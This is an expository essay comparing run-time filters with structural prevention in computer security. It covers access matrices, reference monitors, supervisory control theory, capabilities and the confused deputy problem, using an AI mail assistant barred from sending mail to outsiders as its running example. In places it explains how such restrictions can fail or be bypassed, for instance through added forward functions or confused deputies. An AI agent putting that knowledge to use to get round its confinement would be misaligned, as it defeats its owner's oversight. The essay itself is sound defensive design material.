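# Blocking forbidden actions at run time versus building systems that cannot perform them

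## How a computer system stops an action

Engineers can keep a computer program from doing something in two ways. They can add a mechanism that checks each action the program attempts and blocks the forbidden ones, or they can build the system so that no combination of operations available to the program can perform the forbidden action. For example, a firm that wants to keep customer records from leaving on memory sticks can install software that inspects every copy, or it can buy computers without USB ports. Most systems combine the two approaches, and the people who build and study them disagree about whether the difference is one of principle. The techniques date from the shared computers of the 1960s, and they matter again for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which actions to take.

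The *acting program* is the program being restricted, whether an ordinary application or an AI agent, and the *policy* is the statement of which behaviour is forbidden. An *execution path* is a sequence of steps, each available to the acting program, that ends in a given action. A *filter* is a mechanism somewhere on an execution path that examines an attempted action at run time, while the program is running, and allows, changes or refuses it. *Structural prevention* means building a system so that no execution path ends in a forbidden action.

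### Subjects, resources and the access matrix

A subject is whatever asks for access, usually a user or a running program. A resource, mostly called an "object" in the literature, is whatever the subject asks to use, such as a file, a device, or another program. An action is the kind of use, such as reading or writing. In the lecture slides *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2026) summarizes access control as who can access what in which ways.

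The standard way of writing down the answers is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described in general form. Designers had first added protection to computers to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others. Lampson observed that the reasons are just as strong with "program" in place of "user", and that is the case of interest here, since the person at the keyboard may be perfectly trustworthy while the program is not. His matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the actions that the subject may perform on the resource. For one person's computer, with a mail assistant and a backup program on it, part of the matrix might look like this:

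| | Inbox | Address book | Mail-sending service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | read, delete | read, write | send |
| **Mail assistant** | read | read | |
| **Backup program** | read | read | |

A(s, r) is the set of actions in the cell at row s and column r. The system allows subject s to perform action a on resource r exactly when a is in A(s, r). In Lampson's example, a file-handling program looks up the cell whenever a subject tries to read a file, and refuses if "read" is missing.

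The rights in a cell can change. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with "owner" access to a resource can add rights to it in any row, and a right can carry a flag that lets its holder pass it on. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, show that finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X means checking O'Hara's present rights, then whether O'Hara may change the rights to X, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. So an empty cell alone does not amount to structural prevention, because if some series of permitted changes would fill it, a longer execution path still exists.

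Because the matrix is huge and most of its cells are empty, systems store it in pieces, either by column or by row. Storing it by column gives each resource an *access control list*, which is kept with the resource and records who may do what to it. The inbox's list in the table would let the owner read and delete, and let the mail assistant and the backup program read. Storing it by row gives each subject a set of capabilities, unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. *Access Control*, a course chapter from the University of California, Los Angeles, compares the list to a nightclub doorman who has the members' names, and capabilities to keys that the members carry. The chapter also describes how an operating system checks a list, a process close to the simplest kind of filter. When a program asks to open a file for reading and writing, the system finds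 out which user the program belongs to, fetches the file's list, looks for that user on it, and checks whether the entry covers both kinds of use. If it covers only reading, the program gets an error message and can't open the file.

All of this depends on the program having to ask, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the processor enforce together. *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) describes how the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted "user mode" and the kernel in an unrestricted "kernel mode". If a program in user mode tries to command the disk directly, the processor raises an exception, and the operating system will then probably kill the program. To use the disk, the program must instead make a system call, a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps into the kernel at the same time. The kernel then does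 the work, if the rules allow it, and returns control to the program. Most operating systems offer a few hundred such calls, and early Unix had around twenty. The program requests a service by number and cannot choose where it enters the kernel, so it cannot skip the permission check. The two approaches are already hard to separate here, because the system's structure limits programs to a fixed set of calls and the kernel also filters those calls at run time.

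### The reference monitor

Such checks are of little use if a program can get around them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel planning how the United States Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to reach data they have no clearance for. Locked doors and guarded telephone lines don't stop these users, because they already have access to the computer. The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*, a component that every access to a protected resource must pass through and that compares each access with a list of what that user or program may do.

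Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. First, it must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can also switch it off. Second, the system must always invoke it. Any programs that run with the checks suspended become part of the security machinery, so they must also be tamper-proof and checkable. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The second volume of Anderson's study equates this last condition with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

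The demand for proof came from distrust of testing. Organisations of the time tested a system's security by having "tiger teams" try to break it, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a successful attack reveals some of the flaws, but the system's security remains unknown if the attack fails. Saltzer and Schroeder later traced the problem to the fact that "no unauthorised use" is a negative requirement, so showing that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat.

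Anderson's worked example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. The hardware had a kind of reference monitor, a bounds register that confined a user's program to its own stretch of memory. But the program had to call on GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with bounds checking suspended, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Treating GCOS itself as the monitor does not solve the problem, because it makes the *trusted computing base* too large for anyone to check completely. Engineers use that term for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a policy to hold. With its supporting software, GCOS ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and people had already broken into it in several exercises.

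The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is structural, because it means that no execution path can reach the resource without going through the monitor. A filter that meets Anderson's standard therefore already contains some structural prevention, though the structure only removes ways around the monitor, and the monitor must still block the forbidden action.

### Privilege, mediation and defaults

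Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. They meant the principles more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of them apply directly to the choice between filtering out forbidden actions and building a system that cannot perform them.

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program should run with the smallest set of rights that its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or a mistake and shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given right. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every resource. Saltzer and Schroeder include access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when it is tempting to relax the checks. They are also suspicious of systems that save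 time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the right in the meantime. Complete mediation is a rule for running a filter properly, whereas applying least privilege often means taking the right away, which leaves less to filter.

*Default denial* means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls this "fail-safe defaults," credits it to E. Glaser in 1965, and argues that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism grants access by explicit permission, an error will probably lock out a legitimate user, who will complain. If access is open except to those explicitly excluded, an error will probably let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody will notice in normal use.

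In practice, a system checks each action against either an *allowlist* of permitted actions, refusing everything else, or a *denylist* of forbidden actions, permitting everything else. The glossary entry *allowlist* from NIST, the American standards agency, gives the older name "whitelist", and NIST calls a denylist a "blocklist". NIST rates the allowlist as the stronger of the two for deciding which software may run on a machine, in a requirement that STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* reproduces. A NIST control on network traffic, which CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces, likewise requires the system to refuse all connections except approved ones. Both lists are filters, so even with an allowlist the system must catch each attempt and compare it with the list, but whoever writes the list does not have to think of every bad case in advance.

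### Three mail assistants

Suppose the mail assistant from the table reads its owner's inbox and writes summaries, and the policy forbids it to send the contents of the inbox to outsiders. The matrix alone cannot express this policy, because "send" in a cell covers every recipient and every text. The most general form of Lampson's scheme allows finer rules, because the owner of a resource attaches a small program to it that decides who gets access. Saltzer and Schroeder give examples of rules people might want such programs to enforce, such as allowing access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or giving out the average of a file's figures but never the figures themselves.

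Version A of the assistant can send mail to anyone, and a filter checks each message before it leaves. The execution path is easy to trace. The assistant reads the inbox, copies some of it into a message, addresses the message to a stranger and calls the send function. Every one of those steps is available to it, and the policy holds only if the filter recognises the message for what it is. Version A blocks the action. (If the filter never made a mistake, one might ask whether the last step was really available at all, and that question is already part of the dispute.)

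Version B has no send function and no network access. It shows its summaries on the owner's screen. Because it cannot send mail, there are no outgoing messages to examine or judge. It also cannot mail a summary to its owner's phone, which the owner may well have wanted.

Version C has a send function fixed to its owner's address, so the assistant supplies only the text. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as building a wall around the thing to protect, making a door in it and posting a guard at the door. In those terms, version A has a door and a guard, version B has a wall with no door, and version C has an unguarded door that leads only to the owner.

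There is a good case for putting C with B, because C's send function accepts text but no recipient, so the assistant cannot even express a request to write to a stranger. But the underlying mail software can reach any address, and a line of code sets the destination each time the assistant sends something. If the function instead accepted a recipient from the assistant and then overwrote it with the owner's address, it would be a filter by definition, because it would change an attempted action. Removing the unused recipient field would turn that filter into structure without changing what mail leaves the machine. Similarly, if version A's filter allowed only the owner's address, mail could go only to the owner, as in C. The remaining difference is that the assistant in this version of A could still try to write to a stranger and be refused.

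The classification also depends on how much of the surroundings one counts as part of the system. If the fixed address is stored in a settings file that the assistant has permission to edit, then C has an execution path to outsiders, which can be found by checking the access matrix. If the owner's mailbox forwards everything to a colleague, the contents reach the colleague through a step that the assistant doesn't perform.

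Computer memory has posed the same puzzle for decades. Lampson noted that memory outside the map that translates a program's addresses "cannot be named and is therefore protected", which sounds like structure. Each page inside the map carries its own protection information, which sounds like a filter. Yet *Access Control* says that the operating system does not check a program's use of its own virtual memory at the moment of use, and a footnote adds that the memory hardware does. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of complete isolation between users also relies on hardware that checks every memory reference against a permitted range. Version B may likewise depend on checks if a sandbox (an environment that limits what the program inside it can reach) keeps it off the network by refusing requests.

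People disagree about whether blocking an action differs in principle from having no path to it. Some say the two are the same, because a missing path is a refusal made lower down in the machine, or earlier, when somebody built it. Others say they differ in kind, because a filter has to judge every attempt correctly, while a system with no path has no attempts to misjudge. A third group says they differ in degree, because every restriction depends on some hardware and software working correctly, and A, C and B depend on different amounts of it.

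## The view that the two are the same

The case for treating filtering and structural prevention as the same thing starts from the fact that a record of what a mail assistant did doesn't show whether a filter kept it from sending mail or it had no send function. Defenders of this view can add that the two usual ways of storing an access matrix hold the same information, and that the apparent absence of a path usually depends on a check lower down in the machine.

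### Comparing traces

A *trace* is the sequence of actions in one run of a system. For this argument, a system's behaviour is the set of all traces it can produce. Schneider (2000) represents systems this way in *Enforceable Security Policies*, but leaves open whether the entries in a trace are actions, program states or both.

Take a simplified mail assistant with four states:

```
idle --read--> has read --draft--> has drafted --send--> has sent
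```

The policy forbids sending anything after reading the inbox. One of Schneider's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is almost identical. A run may stop at any point, so the unrestricted assistant has four traces: the empty trace (nothing happens), "read", "read, draft" and "read, draft, send". A state is *reachable* if some trace leads to it from the starting state, and here all four states are reachable.

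A filter for this policy needs a memory with two settings, "clean" and "alert". It starts on clean, switches to alert when the assistant reads the inbox, and blocks every send while on alert. To analyse the assistant and the filter together, one treats each pair of their settings as a single state. Only three of the eight pairs are reachable. The structural alternative is to delete the arrow marked "send" and do without the filter.

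| | Unrestricted | With the filter | Without the "send" arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reachable states** | idle; has read; has drafted; has sent | idle + clean; has read + alert; has drafted + alert | idle; has read; has drafted |
| **Traces** | empty; read; read, draft; read, draft, send | empty; read; read, draft | empty; read; read, draft |

The two restricted assistants have the same traces, and no trace in either leads to the state "has sent". A defender of the view will argue that "no path" means nothing more than this. If a step that the filter always refuses is not really available to the assistant, the filtered assistant meets the definition of structural prevention.

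This comparison leaves out refused attempts to send, because the traces contain only actions that take place. If the traces included refusals, the filtered assistant could produce "read, draft, refused send" and the other could not. The difference doesn't matter to an owner who only cares whether mail leaves the machine, but the two assistants have the same possible traces only if refusals aren't recorded.

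### Supervisors

Control engineers, who deal with factories and communication networks, have a general theory of such combinations. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) describe a process by the sequences of events it can generate, then add a *supervisor* that watches the events so far and disables some of those that could come next. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) write in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a brief history of the field, that Ramadge and Wonham chose the word because a "controller" conventionally forces things to happen, while a supervisor only prevents them.

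Ramadge and Wonham (1989) define the traces of a supervised process in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. Let L be the set of traces of the unsupervised process, and let f(w) be the set of events that the supervisor permits after the trace w. The supervised process has a set of traces L_f, which starts with the empty trace. If w belongs to L_f, then w followed by an event e also belongs to L_f exactly when e is in f(w) and the longer trace is in L. For the mail assistant, f("read, draft") leaves out "send", so L_f contains only the three traces in the table.

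The supervisor can also be a second machine that runs in parallel with the first, where an event occurs only if both machines have an arrow for it. The disabled steps are missing from the second machine's structure, so nothing issues a refusal. Ramadge and Wonham separate the process from its supervisor because that makes problems easier to state, but they concede that for computer systems the separation "might seem artificial". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, a 2018 text on run-time enforcement, classes supervisory control as a technique that rebuilds a program before deployment, although Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor responds to events as they happen.

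One of their examples is a maze of five rooms containing a cat and a mouse. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals. The supervisor has to give both as much freedom as possible while ensuring that they never share a room and can always return to where they started. There are 25 combinations of positions, but a supervisor with two states is enough. When the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its own room, and when the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in. No fixed set of walls could do this, because the door that must be closed while the cat is roaming must be open again once the cat is home. So a machine built to behave the same way without a filter sometimes needs the filter's memory built into it, and removing a part from the original machine is not enough.

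Ramadge and Wonham call an event *controllable* if the supervisor can disable it and *uncontrollable* if it can't, as when a machine breaks down or a network loses a packet. A set of permitted traces is achievable only if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Suppose the mail software automatically copies every draft to a server that outsiders can read, and the supervisor cannot stop the copying. The trace "read, draft" is then no longer safe to permit, because "copy" may follow it. The supervisor has to intervene earlier and disable "draft", which leaves only the empty trace and "read". Ramadge and Wonham prove that the set the designer wanted always contains a largest achievable set, though it may be empty.

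Someone building the system might switch the copying off. Filtering and rebuilding are therefore equivalent only if both can control the same events. The same issue arises in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) point out that a filter can observe a clock tick but cannot prevent it, and that most filters can likewise only observe an administrator giving a user a new role.

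### A proof of equal traces

*Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to proving the view. It compares a monitor that hides forbidden actions from the outside world with a procedure that removes forbidden steps from a program before it runs. In its example, a server should answer each request once but sometimes answers twice. The monitor lets the first answer out, then suppresses the second answer and everything after it. The procedure pairs each state of the server with whatever the policy still requires at that point, then deletes the steps that lead to a second answer.

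The two servers have the same traces, and Aceto and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For every policy that their logic can express, there is a monitor that gives any program the same traces as its rebuilt version. These policies are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite point in a trace. (Schneider had shown that mechanisms which only watch a program run cannot enforce anything outside this class.) Aceto and colleagues also prove that two systems with the same traces satisfy exactly the same safety properties, so the monitored and rebuilt versions of a program comply with the same policies of this kind.

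The same paper contains a result that counts against the view. When the monitor suppresses the second answer, the server carries on as if the answer had gone out, but none of its later actions reach the outside. After one answer, the rebuilt server can always log the request and continue. This difference doesn't appear in the sets of traces, because the monitored server can also log the request, provided that it does so before attempting a second answer. Aceto and colleagues show that no monitor of this type can remove the difference. An observer who knew what each server could do next, as well as what it had done, could tell them apart. I would not give this much weight, since a filter that refuses an action outright and leaves the program in the same state, as in the four-state example, doesn't block the program's later actions in this way.

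The proof assumes that the filter is correct, meaning both *sound* and *transparent*. Basin and colleagues call a filter sound if it stops every run that breaks the policy, and transparent if it stops no run that complies with it. A filter that also blocked the assistant from writing drafts would be sound, but the filtered assistant's traces would no longer match those of the assistant without a send function. The rebuilt program must meet the same two standards, or engineers could satisfy almost any policy by disabling everything.

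Aceto and colleagues also assume that the monitor observes every action and can suppress any of them. Wonham and colleagues explain that under partial observation, a supervisor that can't tell which of two events occurred has to allow for both, and there may then be no single best supervisor.

### Adding a forward function

Even a perfect filter matches the rebuilt program only for the program that both started from. Suppose that the developers give the mail assistant a "forward" function, which passes a message from the inbox straight to another address. The diagram gains an arrow from "has read" to "has sent". What happens next depends on how the engineers had restricted the assistant:

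| Existing restriction | After the developers add "forward" |
|---|---|
| The filter refuses the action named "send" | Forwarded mail leaves the machine |
| The filter refuses everything except "read" and "draft" | The filter refuses to forward |
| The engineers removed the send function | Forwarded mail leaves the machine |
| The engineers removed all access to mail services | Forwarding fails, because it has no mail service to use |

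Before the change, all four versions had the same traces. Afterwards, a filter that knows only the name "send" does worse than an assistant with no access to mail services, but an allowlist does better than an assistant that has lost only its send function. A stark example of the first case is the monitor in the formal model of Aceto and colleagues, which lets through any action for which it has no instructions and every action after that.

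Other changes favour the filter. If a new version of the assistant could send a reply straight after reading, the filter would still block "send". Engineers who had deleted only the arrow from "has drafted" would have to find and delete the new arrow too. Similarly, in the proof, one monitor works for every program that uses the same list of actions, while the rebuilding procedure must be repeated for each program.

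Rebuilding can also be impractical. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have almost ten million states. Removing a step from a program also requires knowing where the step is, whereas a filter can treat the program as a black box.

### Rows and columns

The argument from access control is that access control lists and capabilities store the same matrix, the lists by column and the capabilities by row. The mail assistant's cell for the mail-sending service is empty. With an access control list, the assistant can request to send mail, and the system will refuse. With capabilities, the assistant holds no reference to the service, so it cannot make the request. Both arrangements record the same empty cell, even though the first sounds like a filter and the second like a missing path.

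Lampson also considers keeping the matrix as a single table, in which each line gives a subject, a resource and the permitted actions. The two kinds of list are different ways of sorting those lines, so either is enough to reconstruct the other.

An access control list and a capability list can record the same permissions at a given moment, but they may not stay the same, because different parties may be able to change them. To let the assistant send mail, someone with authority over the mail service's access control list has to add an entry. In a capability system, a program that already holds a reference to the service may be able to pass it to the assistant. Both changes fill the same cell in Lampson's matrix. The matrix can also represent this difference, through its rules about who may change which cells, so the equivalence holds if the two systems share those rules too. Storing the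 matrix by row or by column doesn't guarantee that they do. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, who defend capabilities, reject the equivalence partly because it ignores how rights change.

### Checks underneath missing paths

Version B of the mail assistant, which has no send function and no network access, still needs something to keep it off the network. If it is an ordinary program, the kernel has to refuse its requests for a connection. If its programming language offers no way to refer to a connection, a type checker, which examines code before it runs, has to reject code that would get around the language's rules. If it cannot address the memory where another program keeps its mail, the reason is that the hardware finds no usable entry in the page table, the map that translates the assistant's addresses. In each case, the apparent lack of an ability results from a refusal at a lower level of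 the system.

Lampson's account of capabilities fits this argument. Capabilities are useful only if programs cannot forge them, and most hardware of his time had no special storage for them. He notes that the operating system can simulate such storage on any machine with some form of memory protection. A check of memory addresses then prevents forgery. Schneider puts hardware mechanisms in the same class as firewalls and reference monitors. The steps these mechanisms monitor range from single memory accesses to high-level operations.

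But the chain of checks has to end in machinery that works without anything checking it. Lampson saw a small version of this problem in systems where a resource's owner supplies a program to decide who gets access. Some of those programs must not use other protected resources, or each check would set off another without end. The computer without USB ports is also a counterexample, because no component blocks the memory stick. The claim that every missing path hides a check is nearly right for software on shared hardware, but it isn't true of every system.

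The type checker also fits this view poorly, because it rejects a program before the program runs. It never examines an attempted action, so it is not a filter. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem-provers from his class of monitors because they use information about all of a program's possible runs, and he also excludes mechanisms that modify a program beforehand. Some techniques fall partly on each side of this boundary, such as software fault isolation, which can add memory checks to the program's own code. A defender of the view can broaden "check" to mean anything that rules out an action at any time, but then the claim means little more than that every restriction has a cause.

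The argument also works in reverse. A filter depends on structure to stop programs from going around it, so one could equally say that every filter is structure underneath. This suggests that the two depend on each other, which is a weaker claim than that they are identical. Checks also differ in their risk of error. The memory hardware compares an address with a table entry, while version A's filter has to decide whether a paragraph of ordinary prose reveals something from the inbox.

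### What the view still establishes

If the program is fixed and a correct filter can see and block every relevant action, the two designs produce the same traces. Someone who prefers version B of the mail assistant to version A therefore can't just say that B has no path to the outside. They need a reason to think that A's filter will misjudge or miss a message, that later changes will open a route around the filter, or that refused attempts matter in themselves.

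The view also lets engineers join a filter and a program into one machine and search it for reachable forbidden states, as they would a program with no filter. If a policy only lists forbidden traces, a correctly filtered system complies with it as fully as a rebuilt one, so an owner who wants structural prevention has to specify how the system must be built.

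## The view that a missing path differs in kind

Designers of capability systems are the firmest supporters of the view that a missing path differs in kind from a refusal. They can accept that the two may produce the same traces, but they argue that a filter usually checks whether a program has the right to perform the action it requests, and a program can have that right while acting for someone who doesn't. If that person had no way to express the request, the filter could not wrongly allow it.

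### Numbers instead of names

The chapter *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. They were designing the supervisor (roughly, the kernel) of a computer that would run many people's programs at once. Each computation has a numbered list of capabilities. A capability points to something the computation may use, such as a segment of memory, and records how the computation may use it, such as by reading or writing. The computation refers to a segment by its capability's number on the list.

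Version B of the mail assistant, which shows summaries on the screen and has no send function, might have this list:

| Number | Points to | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inbox | read |
| 1 | Address book | read |
| 2 | Screen | write |

The assistant can ask to read item 0, but it can't ask to send mail, because none of its numbers stands for the mail-sending service. If it asks for item 7, the supervisor has to reject the number, but nothing in the request connects item 7 with mail. Capability designers consider this a difference in kind, because a filter refuses a particular forbidden action, and an assistant limited to the numbered list has no way to specify one.

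Linux "capabilities" are different from capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. Heiser explains that Linux capabilities limit which system calls a process with administrator rights may make. They don't refer to particular files or services, so the arguments for Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities don't apply to them.

### The compiler and the billing file

The standard example of a permission check that passes when it shouldn't comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*. He tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

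1. Tymshare's engineers install a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who runs it can name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers also want statistics on which features of the programming language people use, so they have the compiler write these to a file called STAT, in SYSX. To make this possible they give the compiler a "home files license", which lets a program write to any file in its own directory.
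3. The company's billing records are in another file in SYSX, called BILL.
4. A user who has learned the name of the billing file gives it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asks the operating system to open BILL for writing.
6. The operating system finds that the compiler has a licence to write in SYSX and opens the file. The debugging output overwrites the billing records.

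The compiler is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. The permission check worked correctly. The access matrix has "write" in A(compiler, BILL), so even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would have allowed the action.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It got the user's rights when he ran it, and the engineers had given it the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the user's rights for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply. The operating system received the program's identity, the file's name and the kind of access, none of which showed that the compiler was writing on the user's behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy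 has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a result. A check on the deputy's permissions tests only the second condition.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term *ambient authority* for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone worthy. In Unix, for example, a program presents no credentials when it asks to open a file, and the request succeeds if the account the program runs under has the right to open it.

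Hardy rejects several ways of fixing the problem with a better check in the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in SYSX. The code for debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the licence. To notice that this had made it wrong, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

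Requiring both the user and the compiler to have permission to write to a file would not help either. It would protect BILL, but the compiler could no longer record statistics, because the user has no right to write to STAT. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two, and some rights had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had already grown complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

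### Passing a capability

Hardy's solution is to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler then no longer needs the licence.

| | With file names | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **What the compiler has** | A licence to write anywhere in SYSX | A capability for STAT |
| **What the user supplies** | The name of a file | A capability for a file |
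| **What happens if the user wants to overwrite BILL** | The compiler opens BILL under its licence | The user has no capability for BILL to supply |

Each capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler writes debugging output through the capability the user supplied, so it automatically uses the user's right. The compiler needs no code to recognise sensitive files, even when somebody adds a new one.

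A University of Texas lecture that borrows Hardy's title, *The Confused Deputy*, gives a modern form of this solution. A small launcher program with few rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a Unix program uses to refer to an open file. The operating system still checks permissions, but it checks the launcher's rights when the launcher opens the file. A launcher with no right to write to BILL can't obtain a descriptor to pass on. The check therefore happens earlier, when the program asking for the file is also the one whose rights should count.

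### The reply to the equivalence claim

The confused deputy problem is also relevant to the claim that access control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing one matrix. Miller and colleagues object that the two systems have different rules for changing rights, and that being able to describe both in one notation doesn't make them the same.

Miller and colleagues also point out that access control lists and capabilities point in opposite directions. An access control list points from the resource to the programs or users that may have access. A program therefore needs a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a name that anyone can use. A capability points from the program to the resource, so the reference that identifies the resource can also carry the right to use it. They call this property "no designation without authority", and argue that no system of access control lists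 can have it. The Tymshare user could name a file without having any right to it, and the compiler supplied the right.

The direction of the arrows also affects how finely a system can divide rights. Whoever maintains an access control list has to know its subjects by name, which is hard if thousands of short-lived programs come and go. In practice, such lists refer to user accounts, and every program a person runs gets that person's rights. In a capability system, each running copy of a program can have its own list of capabilities. The owner of the mail assistant could give it access to the inbox alone, without opening a new account for it.

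Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that this comparison sets improved capabilities against unimproved access control lists. He recalled that VMS, an older operating system, could combine a file's list with others, including one for the running program. Frantz (2015) replied that the paper adds nothing to the capability model, since systems of the 1970s already worked as it describes. Leichter still has a point about the lists. Miller and colleagues themselves say that access control lists lack fine-grained subjects "in practice", and Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, see no theoretical barrier to an access control system having every property on Miller's list except the union of naming and authority. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends mainly on that property.

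Rajani and colleagues prove that this property makes a difference. In their small programming language, every memory location has an owner, and a policy determines whose locations each piece of code may write to. They run the language under two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks every write. Under the capability rules, writes need no check because the system checks every value that the code computes or receives, and halts the program if the value is a write capability that the code is not entitled to use.

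The access control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but the reverse is false. Suppose some code may write to location r1 but not to r2, and tries to store a reference to r2 in r1. The access control rules permit this because the code is only writing to r1, but the capability rules halt it because the code may not hold a write reference to r2. This result doesn't conflict with an earlier equivalence proof by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, because that proof left out the union of naming and authority.

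The proof gives only partial support to the view that a missing path differs in kind. Both sets of rules prevent all unauthorised writes, so they differ in what a program can hold and pass on, not in whether they protect r2 from this code. The capability rules also inspect every value at run time, so they filter which references a program can acquire. Rajani and colleagues describe their rules as an idealisation. Practical systems instead make capabilities unforgeable, and can then treat whatever a program obtains as authorised. The drawback is that a capability leaked by a bug also counts as authorised.

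### Alice, Bob and Carol

Whether a program can ever obtain a capability depends on how capabilities spread. In an *object-capability* system, the kind that Miller and colleagues defend, everything is an object that can hold capabilities for other objects. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along the capabilities they hold. The literature gives the objects human names. Suppose that Alice is a program with capabilities for Bob, a printer, and Carol, a document:

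```
Before:   Alice -> Bob    Alice -> Carol
Message:  Alice sends Bob a copy of her capability for Carol
After:    Alice -> Bob    Alice -> Carol    Bob -> Carol
```

Alice needed both of her original arrows to make this introduction. Without a capability for Bob, she could not have sent him anything, and without one for Carol, she could not have given him access to Carol. This is what Miller and colleagues mean by requiring that a right be passed only along an existing connection.

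Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), lists all the ways Bob can get a capability for Carol. Bob may have had it when the system started, Bob may have created Carol, Bob's creator may have supplied it when creating Bob, or an object that holds capabilities for both may introduce them.

It follows that separate pieces of the graph stay separate, where a piece is a set of objects linked by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. An introduction adds an arrow between Bob and Carol, but both were already in Alice's piece. A newly created object belongs to its creator's piece, as does everything its creator can give it. Dropping a capability can split a piece. Because none of these steps joins two pieces, two objects that start in different pieces can never reach each other, whatever code they contain.

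*Confinement* means keeping a program's access, or the information it handles, from spreading beyond a fixed set of objects. In an object-capability system, this depends on whether the graph connects that set to anything else, so nobody has to predict what the confined program will try. Questions about future access are often much harder, as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example showed. Miller adds that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for changing rights under which no procedure can always answer such a question.

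Real programs are rarely in pieces of their own. The mail assistant has to be started by something, so suppose a shell starts it:

```
shell -> assistant       shell -> mail-sending service
assistant -> inbox       assistant -> screen
```

The assistant and the mail-sending service are in the same piece because the shell connects them. But only the shell has a capability for the service, so only the shell could introduce the assistant to it. The owner has to trust the shell not to do this, but doesn't need to examine the assistant's code. If the shell gives up its capability for the service before it starts the assistant, the assistant and the service are in separate pieces, and the owner doesn't need to trust the shell on this point either.

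The argument depends on capabilities spreading only in the ways Miller lists. In 1984, Boebert argued that capability systems could not keep a program with access to secrets from leaking them to a less secure level. A program at the lower level could save its own write capability in memory that the program with secrets was allowed to read, and that program could then use the capability to leak the secrets. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so a program can be allowed to read data from the lower level but not capabilities. Boebert's argument does hold for any system that can't distinguish transferring capabilities from transferring data, as when a capability is just a secret number.

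Programming languages have to give up some features to meet the same condition. C++ lets programs forge references by turning integers into them. *Capabilities* (2023), lecture slides from Aarhus University, lists what Joe-E, a restricted form of Java, has to remove. Among other things, Joe-E forbids changeable global variables, which would let objects communicate without a capability, and removes library functions that give access to files. Even then, the graph covers only communication that the system's rules recognise. Miller sets covert channels aside, so the argument doesn't rule out signals sent through, say, the timing of a program's work.

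### Permission and authority

An arrow in the graph shows what a program may use directly. Miller calls this *permission*, and distinguishes it from *authority*, which covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs. In his example, Alice has permission to write to a password file and Bob does not. Because Alice writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority to write to the file. *Capabilities* points out that the Tymshare user likewise had authority over the billing file without permission. To be sure that no execution path leads from the assistant to an outsider, an owner needs to limit the assistant's authority, which a table of permissions doesn't do.

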